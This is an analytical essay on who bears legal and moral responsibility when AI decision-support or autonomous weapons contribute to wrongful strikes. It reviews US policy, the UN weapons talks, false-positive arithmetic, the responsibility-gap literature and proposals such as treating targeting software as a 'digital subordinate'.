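Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so the colonel is not liable under it in the careful version. The colonel is not liable at the ICC in the careless version either, because negligence about the target is not a war crime there. In the reckless version, the colonel's liability depends on whether the court treats the captain's recklessness as a war crime. If it does, the prosecution would still need to show something such as several earlier complaints that the captain ignored analysts, and that the colonel failed to act on them. American prosecutors could more simply charge the colonel with dereliction for neglecting those complaints, whether or not the captain had committed a crime.

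## The view that the person who approves the strike remains answerable

Suppose software, rather than a drone crew, had drawn the captain's attention to the white saloon. The software matched the car to the intelligence warning and displayed it with a high score and a button to approve the strike. People who think the approver remains answerable would still judge the captain by what the captain knew and checked, and by whether a reasonable commander would have fired.

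This is the official American position. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, Lyngaas reports. The same idea helps explain the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. If commanders alone answer for how they use a tool, its maker has little standing to add its own limits. Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

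### Why a new tool might change nothing

The law of armed conflict binds people, so whoever plans or approves an attack still has the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, regardless of a computer's recommendation. Gary Corn, a former legal counsel at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable in the Minab strike to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it.

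Some critics reply that the usual justification for civilian deaths covers only those that an attacker foresees but does not intend, and that software cannot intend anything. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter written for a US Defense Department institute, points out that no weapon can, including a cruise missile, and argues that the intentions that matter are those of the commander who authorises its use. For Filler, a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it is in the same moral position as one who orders fire on an unverified report.

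Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a chain of responsibility always exists, because a series of human decisions leads up to the use of any such system. In the captain's case, an engineer chose the training data, a test team passed the software, a general accepted it for use, and a staff officer set the score above which a car appears on the screen. Filler similarly holds developers responsible for the flaws they could have foreseen, operators for using the system sensibly in its setting, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules around it.

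Identifying the chain of people involved does not establish that any one of them was at fault, though, and Filler addresses this gap with a naval custom. If a ship collides through negligence while its captain is asleep, the Navy removes the captain on the grounds that he built a crew that could not act responsibly without supervision. The penalty is professional and needs no proof of a crime, so it could also apply to a commander whose staff approved bad recommendations overnight. It is unclear whether armed forces would apply it to mistaken attacks. The Navy found no fault with Captain Rogers, even though he was awake when the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

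Defenders have a better answer to the complaint that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its results. Filler notes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too. Software can at least record the information it received and the options it rejected, and investigators can use that record against the person who approved the strike. The Vincennes case supports this, because the Aegis tapes showed errors in the crew's memories. But those tapes held simple measurements, whereas a targeting program's log may show that it gave a car a high score without showing why.

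West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, compares AI with older weapons. In West's view, there have always been civilian deaths in war for which no one in the chain of command could be criminally liable, though critics assume otherwise. West therefore compares AI with the accountability that already existed, and thinks it does not leave states and commanders less accountable. Under the duty to take precautions, a commander should use a system where feasible if it identifies targets better than the staff can, and must not rely on it if it does worse. Filler agrees that there is a moral objection to refusing a better tool, since the commander accepts harm that the tool could have avoided.

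This view reflects a worry that if commanders could blame a program, they would have a reason to use one for the strikes they least wanted to defend. Filler calls this a "moral car wash", in which a leader comes to see a killing as something the system authorised.

### What governments have written down

The main American text is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to a program that only proposes targets, but Lyngaas reports that the Pentagon's 2020 AI guidelines contain much the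 same phrase about judgement.

That wording does not require a person to approve each target. West reads the American position as allowing weapons to choose their own targets if the commander is capable of appropriate judgement and exercised it when deciding to deploy them. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator has always been in the loop, as the department maintains in the directive. That claim goes further than the requirement.

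The Pentagon chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Many campaigners and scholars prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that emerged from UN talks in 2014 and still has no agreed definition. West recounts the American objection, made in a 2018 working paper, that an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. Judgment in the American sense covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the appropriate amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. The distinction is sensible, but an inspector or a court has little to measure an officer against when the standard varies this much.

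The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September, but it appears that no revised version had been published by early December. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", AP reports. Accountability is one of its four headings, but according to Mondaq's summary, that section covers free speech, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and does not address mistaken strikes.

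The Pentagon has revised its targeting manual, but the public can read only the 2018 edition. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished edition from April 2026. That edition predicts a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but it offers no guidance on them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both statements can be true, since the manual's new chapter is about the future. But the official position has so far relied on a person making the decision, which is a different job from monitoring.

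Some in Congress want a firmer rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

Other governments have accepted language close to the Pentagon's. The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls on those states to ensure that personnel take appropriate care in developing and using military AI, that defence staff can audit the systems, and that users know a system's limits well enough to resist automation bias. "Appropriate care" is not a term from the law of armed conflict or from criminal law, so West interprets it as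 requiring commanders and operators to make a conscious decision about the particular system in its particular setting. That decision must be informed by how the system works, their training on it, the target and its surroundings, and the law.

Diplomats at the UN have been trying for more than a decade to agree on something stronger for autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Hepworth and colleagues note that this group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and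 control", which includes each camp's preferred word.

The conference ended on 21 November in a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had asked for negotiations a month earlier at the UN General Assembly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. Such a treaty would probably have little effect on the captain's case, because the talks concern weapons that pick their own targets, and the captain approves each target.

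### What appropriate care would ask of a commander

A commander cannot weigh a recommendation without knowing how often the system is wrong. West's list of what commanders need to know includes how well the system tells fighters from civilians and how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the system misses fighters, which frustrates the mission, or how often it flags civilians, which can get them killed.

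An error rate also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Filler imagines software trained in cities to classify certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary, but the software will still flag it, as specified. Filler blames the person who relied on the certificate without considering the surroundings. A court might be more lenient, because an officer who uses an officially approved tool in the way the army taught seems to be acting as most reasonable officers would. Training therefore has to cover the system's weaknesses as well as how to operate it.

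A system that passed every test can still make a bad recommendation if its data is old. West wants commanders to ask how often staff update the data and how the system weighs new information against old. Intelligence officers were using out-of-date maps when they mistakenly picked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target. Software using the same maps could have made the same mistake faster.

The person who approves a strike also needs time to use this knowledge. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier definitions, say that meaningful human control includes a way to intervene and enough time to understand the information and act on it. A real check requires evidence the software did not supply, such as a photograph taken that morning or the opinion of an analyst who has not seen the software's score.

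West also asks whether the system tends to leave doubtful targets alone, and whether staff can set it never to propose some targets, such as children or hospitals, even where the law might allow an attack. West takes up Margulies's proposal that units should keep testing and monitoring a system after they deploy it, and be able to shut it down at any time.

Failing to take appropriate care carries no criminal penalty, but orders could create one. The careless captain risked a charge of dereliction because standing orders required a second look at the video. An order to check the date of the imagery before approving an AI recommendation would work the same way, and would be much easier to enforce than a general duty to use judgement.

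### A list of 27,800 people

An officer approving a strike needs to know what share of the people flagged are civilians, but is often told only what share of civilians are wrongly flagged. In a hypothetical region of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 are fighters. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians, which makes it far more accurate than the system in the earlier example. It flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians, so civilians make up 35 per cent of the 27,800 people flagged.

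The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this system classifies 98.8 per cent of adults correctly, but nearly all of those adults are civilians it did not flag and whom nobody had suspected.

A reasonable commander should conclude that a flag is grounds for investigating someone, not for attacking them. Without other information, the chance that a flagged person is a civilian is about one in three. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. No treaty sets a percentage for doubt, but a one-in-three chance is surely enough. An officer who approved the whole list would be ordering attacks on 9,800 civilians, not counting bystanders.

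A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose that analysts watch each person on the list and confirm 90 per cent of the fighters and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the civilians. That leaves 16,200 fighters and 490 civilians, so civilians make up about 3 per cent of the confirmed targets. If the analysts only look again at the phone records that the software used, they may confirm nearly everybody, and civilians will still make up close to 35 per cent of the targets, even though the paperwork would show two checks in both cases.

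If an independent check takes 20 minutes a person, ten analysts working twelve-hour shifts would need 77 days to get through the list, and much of the data would be stale by then. A commander who wants the work finished in a week with the same staff has in effect decided to skip the check.

Another choice is a stricter threshold. If the system flagged only 60 per cent of the fighters but just 0.1 per cent of the civilians, the list would contain 12,000 fighters and 980 civilians, and the civilian share would fall below 8 per cent. However, the system would miss 8,000 fighters instead of 2,000. Defenders of the approver's responsibility have a strong argument here, because an officer, not the software, has to decide how many missed fighters are worth one wrongly flagged civilian, and can later explain that decision.

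The commander would need to repeat the exercise after moving to a quieter province. If only 2,000 of the million adults there were fighters, the same software would flag 1,800 of them and 9,980 civilians, so about 85 per cent of the people on the list would be civilians.

A commander who has seen these figures and orders a strike based only on the system's flag comes close to recklessness, while one who never asked for them is again safer from the gravest charges. Filler would treat that ignorance as the failure, because a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. That would work as a rule for removing officers from command, but a prosecutor would still have to prove whatever state of mind the charge requires.

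### Whether pressing the button shows control

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told its members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reports. The person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation. Mysyshyn said that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation before it did harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that it is difficult at such speeds to determine whether anyone exercised real discernment before a strike.

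If they are right, Hegseth's statement that humans make the decisions could be true of every strike, and an investigator could still learn very little from it. An officer who approves 300 recommendations in a shift has made 300 decisions on paper, but how many of them involved any judgement is a question of fact. Researchers have now studied that question in experiments with reviewers.

The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 an Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught the eye of one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, celebrating his wedding. An officer far away, deciding whether to approve a strike on that car, would have been just as likely to get it wrong whether software or a drone crew had reported the machine gun. The brothers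 survived because Ellison was close enough to see a face and had a moment to think.

Joseph Chapa, another witness and a former officer who studies military ethics, explained that a small change in a statistical system's input can substantially change its output, and that people may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. In such cases, Filler's audit trail would show who approved the strike and when, but might not show whether that person could have noticed the error.

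Defenders concede some of this. Filler writes that requiring a human in the loop is meaningless if the human gives only procedural approval. Defenders reply that the final approval was never the only judgement that mattered, and that when nobody can intervene in time, what counts is the judgement commanders exercised earlier, when they tested the system, set its limits and decided how fast the staff would work. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the compatible point at the hearing that if commanders decide beforehand that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is working within limits that people chose.

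Hepworth and colleagues build a model on this reply. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system by someone who can intervene, and object that it wastes the speed of autonomous machines and may be impossible when an enemy disrupts communications. They would replace it with meaningful human command, in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the execution to the machine, much as commanders in many Western armies already do with junior leaders.

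In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has ordered it to send a message with a recommendation if a detour will add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when it is already under way.

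Approval given afterwards is fine for an ambulance. If the vehicle carried a missile and exceeded its limits on targets during the same radio failure, the approval would come after people were dead. The comparison with junior leaders is also weak, because a lieutenant who exceeds orders can face a court-martial and a machine cannot. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust on which this style of command depends does not extend to machines, and they propose relying instead on confidence in the machine's behaviour. That confidence has to come from testing, so the model needs the same error rates that the captain needed.

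The defenders' reply defeats the claim that nobody decided anything, but it also changes who ought to answer. If a general expects the staff to approve a thousand targets a day, and this leaves an officer 90 seconds for each, the mistake is the general's even though the officer gave the approval. Filler sees a danger that operators who had no practical means of intervening will be blamed while their seniors plead that they did not know. The Pentagon's formula names both the operator and the chain of command but leaves open how to divide the blame between them. The general will seldom be liable under command responsibility, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and an officer with 90 seconds may not have committed one. A charge of dereliction of duty, or removal from command, would fit the general's mistake better.

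Even then, an investigator would have to show what the general could have found out about the system's errors. A conscientious commander who asks for the error rate in real operations may find that nobody has measured it. Feldstein asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties include information about AI involvement, which the law does not specifically require.

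## The view that AI leaves some wrongful deaths with nobody to blame

If nobody has measured how often a targeting system errs in real operations, a commander who relies on it may be unable to foresee a strike that kills a family. The engineers may not have foreseen it either, and a court cannot try software. Critics use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine contributes to a wrongful harm and it would be unfair to blame any person for it. This is a stronger claim than the complaint that armed forces shield their own members, because these critics think even an honest investigation would sometimes find nobody to blame.

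### From lifts to killer robots

This view takes its name from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper mostly about civilian machines. The paper starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. Instructions for use, written or implied, normally determine who had control. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

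Learning machines do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that keeps adapting to traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which loses the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

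*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft made the decision.

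Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Programmers do not control what a sufficiently autonomous machine does once it has learned from its surroundings.
3. The commander who sends the machine into action does not control its choice of target.
4. Nobody can blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
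5. So when such a machine kills wrongfully and no one was negligent, there is no one to blame.
6. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.
7. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias makes the points about control, but expects societies to keep using learning machines anyway. Sparrow adds the steps about punishment and justice, and concludes that armed forces should not deploy the weapons.

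Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. And holding them responsible for what a truly autonomous machine does would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow accepts that neither reason excuses carelessness. A team could still be to blame if it trained a system to recognise gunmen without any examples of children carrying sticks.

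The step about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow considers a comparison with artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for them. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do usually knows this, and has full control over whether to release it near civilians. The gap in responsibility is then limited to weapons that seemed entirely reliable and failed in a way nobody had seen before.

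Two replies to Sparrow try to close this remaining gap in responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke uses the military chain of command to settle who is responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This might be enough to require a resignation, but a criminal court could hardly imprison a general for volunteering to answer for something the general could not foresee.

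Sparrow grants that we could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but he argues that this would punish the robot only if it suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A robot like that would be a moral person, so there would be little point in sending it to die instead of a soldier. Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons seem to agree that legal responsibility stays with humans, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva.

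Sparrow argues that justice requires someone to take responsibility for killing people, because otherwise they are treated like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if it is typically impossible to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He is concerned with the responsibility of individuals, whereas SIPRI (2022) treats state responsibility as a complementary route to accountability.

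### When a person approves the target

The claim that the commander is not to blame seems to fail when the AI is a decision-support system. The captain who approved the strike on the white saloon chose that car and could have refused. Sparrow concedes that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, though he expects the pace of combat to eventually remove people from the decision.

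He also sees that approval doesn't remove the problem entirely. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot is free not to fire but doesn't know about the error. Control in Matthias's sense requires both knowledge and freedom, so the pilot lacks it.

Matthias says human supervision cannot restore control when the machine has information the supervisor lacks, or when it handles too many variables too quickly for a person to supervise. He mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Requiring a specialist to confirm each result would defeat the program's purpose.

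This objection is overstated for most targeting, because an officer with independent evidence can catch errors without redoing the software's work. It is much more convincing when the software has picked a person out from thousands of phone records and the officer has nothing else to compare the recommendation with.

Human approval does not affect the arguments about programmers and about punishing machines. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites the observation that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons work similarly until someone or something applies force. Both match sensor data against stored profiles, and an armed force could convert one into the other. Bo, who studies international criminal law, thinks it is more useful to ask how control is spread among the people who build, train and use a system.

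Spreading control among many people can itself create a gap in responsibility. If twenty people each contribute a little to a bad strike, perhaps none contributed enough to deserve much blame. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. It can arise without AI, as Margulies's account of many small errors in a single strike shows. AI adds the possibility that one of the decisive errors was not a human one.

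For decision support, the moral argument holds only if the person approving the strike had good grounds to trust the system and no practical way to notice the error, and nobody earlier in the process was careless. These conditions are fairly narrow, though some cases may well meet them. A case does not meet them if the force skipped the testing or left its officers no time to check.

### Who performs the act

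A criminal court has to consider the elements of a crime separately, beginning with the act. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that the person who uses the weapon to carry out an attack performs the act, even if an algorithm selects the target. On this view, if the system fails and hits civilians, the attack is still the user's, as it would be if a conventional missile malfunctioned. Gaeta rejects the argument of some legal theorists that a robot acts when it moves its arm, which would make it hard to say that its user attacked anyone.

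This settles the point for autonomous weapons, and the point is even easier to establish for the captain, who approved a particular car. Gaeta also notes that treaties describe the act differently. "Launching" an attack seems to mean the actual use of violence, while "directing" one, the phrase in the Rome Statute, seems to cover every step of the decision. On that reading, an officer who proposed the car as a target might also have performed part of the act. Performing the act is not enough for guilt, however, and most of the difficulty lies in proving the person's state of mind.

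### What the approver knew

Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the gap as arising both when a human relies on an algorithm and when an algorithm acts alone. In either case, there may be no one with the state of mind the crime requires. The captain who trusts a high score believes the car holds a bomb, and the ICC's requirement of intent and knowledge protects almost any sincere belief of that kind.

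Lowering the requirement to recklessness would seem to solve this. Bo examined that possibility in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), which covers AI-supported targeting and semi-autonomous weapons. According to Gaeta, Bo argues that the ICC could punish most indiscriminate attacks only if "intentionally" attacking civilians includes the most serious kinds of risk-taking.

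Even the lower standard, recklessness, would often not be met, because it depends on perceiving a risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of Bo's article, explains that machines change the conditions in which people perceive risk. If the captain's screen shows a 94 per cent match but nothing about the minutes when the car was out of the camera's view, the captain may never notice the danger.

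Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, distinguishes reliability from predictability. A system can do its job nearly all the time and still fail in ways that nobody can anticipate. Greipl focuses mainly on people who deliberately use such systems to commit crimes, and warns that unpredictability could make it hard to prove that even they knew what would happen.

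A commander may therefore know how often a system fails without knowing where it will fail next. Suppose an officer approves 300 targets in a shift, after independent checks have reduced the share of civilians among them to 3 per cent. The officer can reasonably believe that any given target is a fighter. But about nine of the 300 will be civilians, and if the errors are independent of one another, the chance that none of the targets is a civilian is roughly 1 in 9,000.

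So the officer is practically certain that some of the day's strikes will kill civilians by mistake. A prosecutor could argue that this certainty counts as knowledge, but the argument would probably fail. Courts judge one attack at a time, and the law does not usually treat builders as knowingly killing workers just because they know that, over enough large projects, some will die. The figure is more useful against the general who chose the pace and the threshold, since it shows what the general accepted. But the general could reply that any other method would also have killed civilians.

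Kevin Jon Heller, a critic of the gap argument, objects that soldiers who make honest mistakes without AI also escape conviction. Bo agrees that a gap already exists but does not think the law should accept it as inevitable.

Critics sometimes blame AI for an accountability gap even when people knew enough to answer for the strike. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) cite a late-2023 Israeli strike on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, as an example of AI complicating accountability. An experimental AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls. Commanders approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. But the tool located the intended target, and the commanders, who had been warned about the destruction, were responsible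 for judging whether the expected harm was excessive.

### Failing to stop an attack

Someone may also be guilty for failing to stop an autonomous weapon. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead heads for a bus full of civilians. The operator could suspend the attack but does not. The operator's guilt may depend on whether they failed to see the danger or saw it and let the attack continue. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a 2023 article by Bo on the same problem.

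The operator may have broken the duty to cancel an unlawful attack, but breaking a rule of war is not always a crime. The Rome Statute also has no general provision that treats a failure to act as equivalent to an act. A prosecutor would also have to show that the operator had time to intervene. Dickinson describes systems for shooting down incoming rockets that give a person only a brief chance to override them.

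This matters less for the captain, because approving a strike is a positive act. It could matter while the missile is in the air, if the video shows a child and the crew can still steer the missile into a field. It would matter far more if every recommendation from the software were carried out unless someone objected within a minute. A prosecutor would then have to build a case on an omission, the operator's failure to object. Whoever chose that design would have made the operator harder to convict, perhaps unintentionally.

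### Causation when nobody can explain the score

Gaeta points out that the Rome Statute's crime of directing an attack against civilians is complete once the attack takes place, so an ICC prosecutor does not have to prove that it killed anyone. The equivalent grave breach in Additional Protocol I does require death or serious injury, and an American homicide charge requires a death.

Scharf and Bazzy expect causation to be difficult to prove because harm often results from several AI systems and people interacting, and because even the designers may be unable to explain an output. This seems less of an obstacle to blaming the person who approved the strike. The missile hit the white saloon because the captain ordered the strike, however the software arrived at its score.

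Causation is harder to prove against people further removed from the strike. To convict an engineer over a bad training set, prosecutors would need to show that better data would have produced a different recommendation. One way is to run the recorded inputs through both the same version of the software and a version trained on corrected data, then compare the scores. If the armed force has updated the system since the strike and kept no copy of the earlier version, experts may be unable to make this comparison. Keeping a copy costs little, so a force that fails to do so has created part of the gap in accountability itself.

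### Whether programmers can be liable

Programmers make choices that shape thousands of later strikes, but they may be the hardest people to convict. A war crime needs a link to an armed conflict, and Gaeta observes that programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in view. She raises a possible solution based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. If courts treated that duty as binding on the individuals who develop or acquire the weapon, a serious failure to check might become a crime. Gaeta says the idea needs more work. It would also have limited reach, since neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol.

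According to Gaeta's summary, Bo argues by contrast that programmers could be responsible for war crimes if they were able to understand and foresee the risk of a crime. Bo's reason is that programmers partly decide how a system will apply the law and respond to its surroundings, and that this control continues after the user takes over.

The peacetime objection is convincing for a missile that engineers finished ten years before the war, but much weaker for targeting software that they keep adjusting during the war. Scharf and Bazzy cite the head of an Israeli technology organisation as saying that reservists from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft had given the military expertise and access to key technologies. An engineer who lowers a system's threshold because commanders want more targets that week is working on that war, and may know which errors will become more common.

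Prejudice in the software raises a different problem. Scharf and Bazzy give the example of a developer who believes people of colour are more likely to be terrorists and so trains a model mainly on images of them. The resulting errors would come from a human decision, so they would be somebody's fault. But if the developer sincerely believed that the system identified terrorists correctly, the prejudice would again help the defence on any charge that required knowledge. A test team, a general who accepted the system and an officer who approved the target would also normally stand between the developer and the death.

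### The moral crumple zone

When people cannot blame the engineers or the generals, they may blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, an operator with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in handling such a failure, lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

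A criminal case that Gaeta describes shows how hard it can be to recognise a crumple zone. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot went through a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car, and a court convicted the driver. Tesla sold Autopilot as an aid that needed constant supervision, so the driver had accepted a duty to watch the road. But in December 2023 the US road safety regulator found that the crash risk could increase when drivers using the steering feature did not stay responsible for the car. Tesla had to update its software to make sure drivers paid attention. The driver may have been careless and may also have been using a product that made carelessness likely.

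Sparrow wrote that if we hold the commanding officer responsible for everything an autonomous weapon does, we risk punishing officers for things they could not control. He concluded that these weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

In a responsibility gap, nobody is blamed for a wrongful death because nobody deserves blame. A crumple zone is the opposite failure, in which someone gets more blame than they deserve, often because other people who deserve it escape.

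A single strike can leave nobody criminally liable for wrongful deaths and still lead to the punishment of someone who had almost no control over them. Suppose a captain had 90 seconds to approve the software's recommendation and no way to see that children were there. Prosecutors drop the manslaughter charge because the captain perceived no risk, and they find no one else who did. The captain's superior, needing to show that the army has acted, issues a reprimand for poor judgement, and the captain is never promoted again. This can happen because a conviction requires proof of a guilty state of mind, while a reprimand requires only a superior's opinion. The reprimand may also make the lack of criminal liability harder to notice, since the file now names someone at fault.

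The two failures call for different reforms. People worried about gaps want to make convictions easier, for instance by punishing negligence. If a legislature does only that, the officer whose name is on the approval will be the easiest person to convict, and the crumple zone will get worse. Reform also has to hold accountable the people who set the pace and accepted the system.

### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

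Scharf and Bazzy rely on existing doctrines. They propose that judges treat an AI decision-support system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it. Commanders would then have duties towards the software like those they have towards troops. They would have to train it, which means designing, testing and updating it so that it complies with the law. They would also have to monitor it, intervene to prevent violations, and seek out information about its failings rather than accept its recommendations blindly.

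Command responsibility is attractive here because it has a lower standard of fault, which is met if a commander should have known. Scharf and Bazzy would apply that standard to software and would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each has authority over some part of the system. They accept that nobody can discipline a program, so the humans responsible would be disciplined instead.

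Scharf and Bazzy's second idea is to treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans as its accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had charged Katanga as a principal, but the judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed significantly, including by supplying weapons, to a group that committed the crimes. By analogy, someone who knowingly contributes to a dangerous targeting system could be an accessory to the unlawful attacks that result. They think this would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works.

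Scharf and Bazzy prefer both ideas to strict liability, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove any fault. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake have argued for strict liability based on the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal used to hold members of a group liable for foreseeable crimes outside the group's plan. Scharf and Bazzy answer that this doctrine still requires some fault, that the special court for Cambodia refused to apply it, and that the Rome Statute does not include it.

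They also object that strict liability would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, at a time when states are reluctant to accept binding rules. Negotiations might reopen the Geneva Conventions and leave them weaker.

Their choice seems right, and the captain's case gives another reason for it. Strict liability would make even the careful captain a war criminal, which would write the moral crumple zone into law. If officers could go to prison for using a system, they would also have a reason to refuse it even when it made fewer mistakes than their staff.

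### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

In a 2023 article called *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*, the international law scholar Alessandra Spadaro rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. She argues that command responsibility governs relations between people. Commanders control soldiers by giving orders that they can understand, obey or defy, and by punishing those who commit crimes, whereas they simply use weapons. Spadaro would apply the doctrine only to a commander's human subordinates who use or deploy the weapon.

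Her objection applies even more strongly to a program that only gives advice. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that AI has no capacity for intent. If the software cannot commit a crime, its commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

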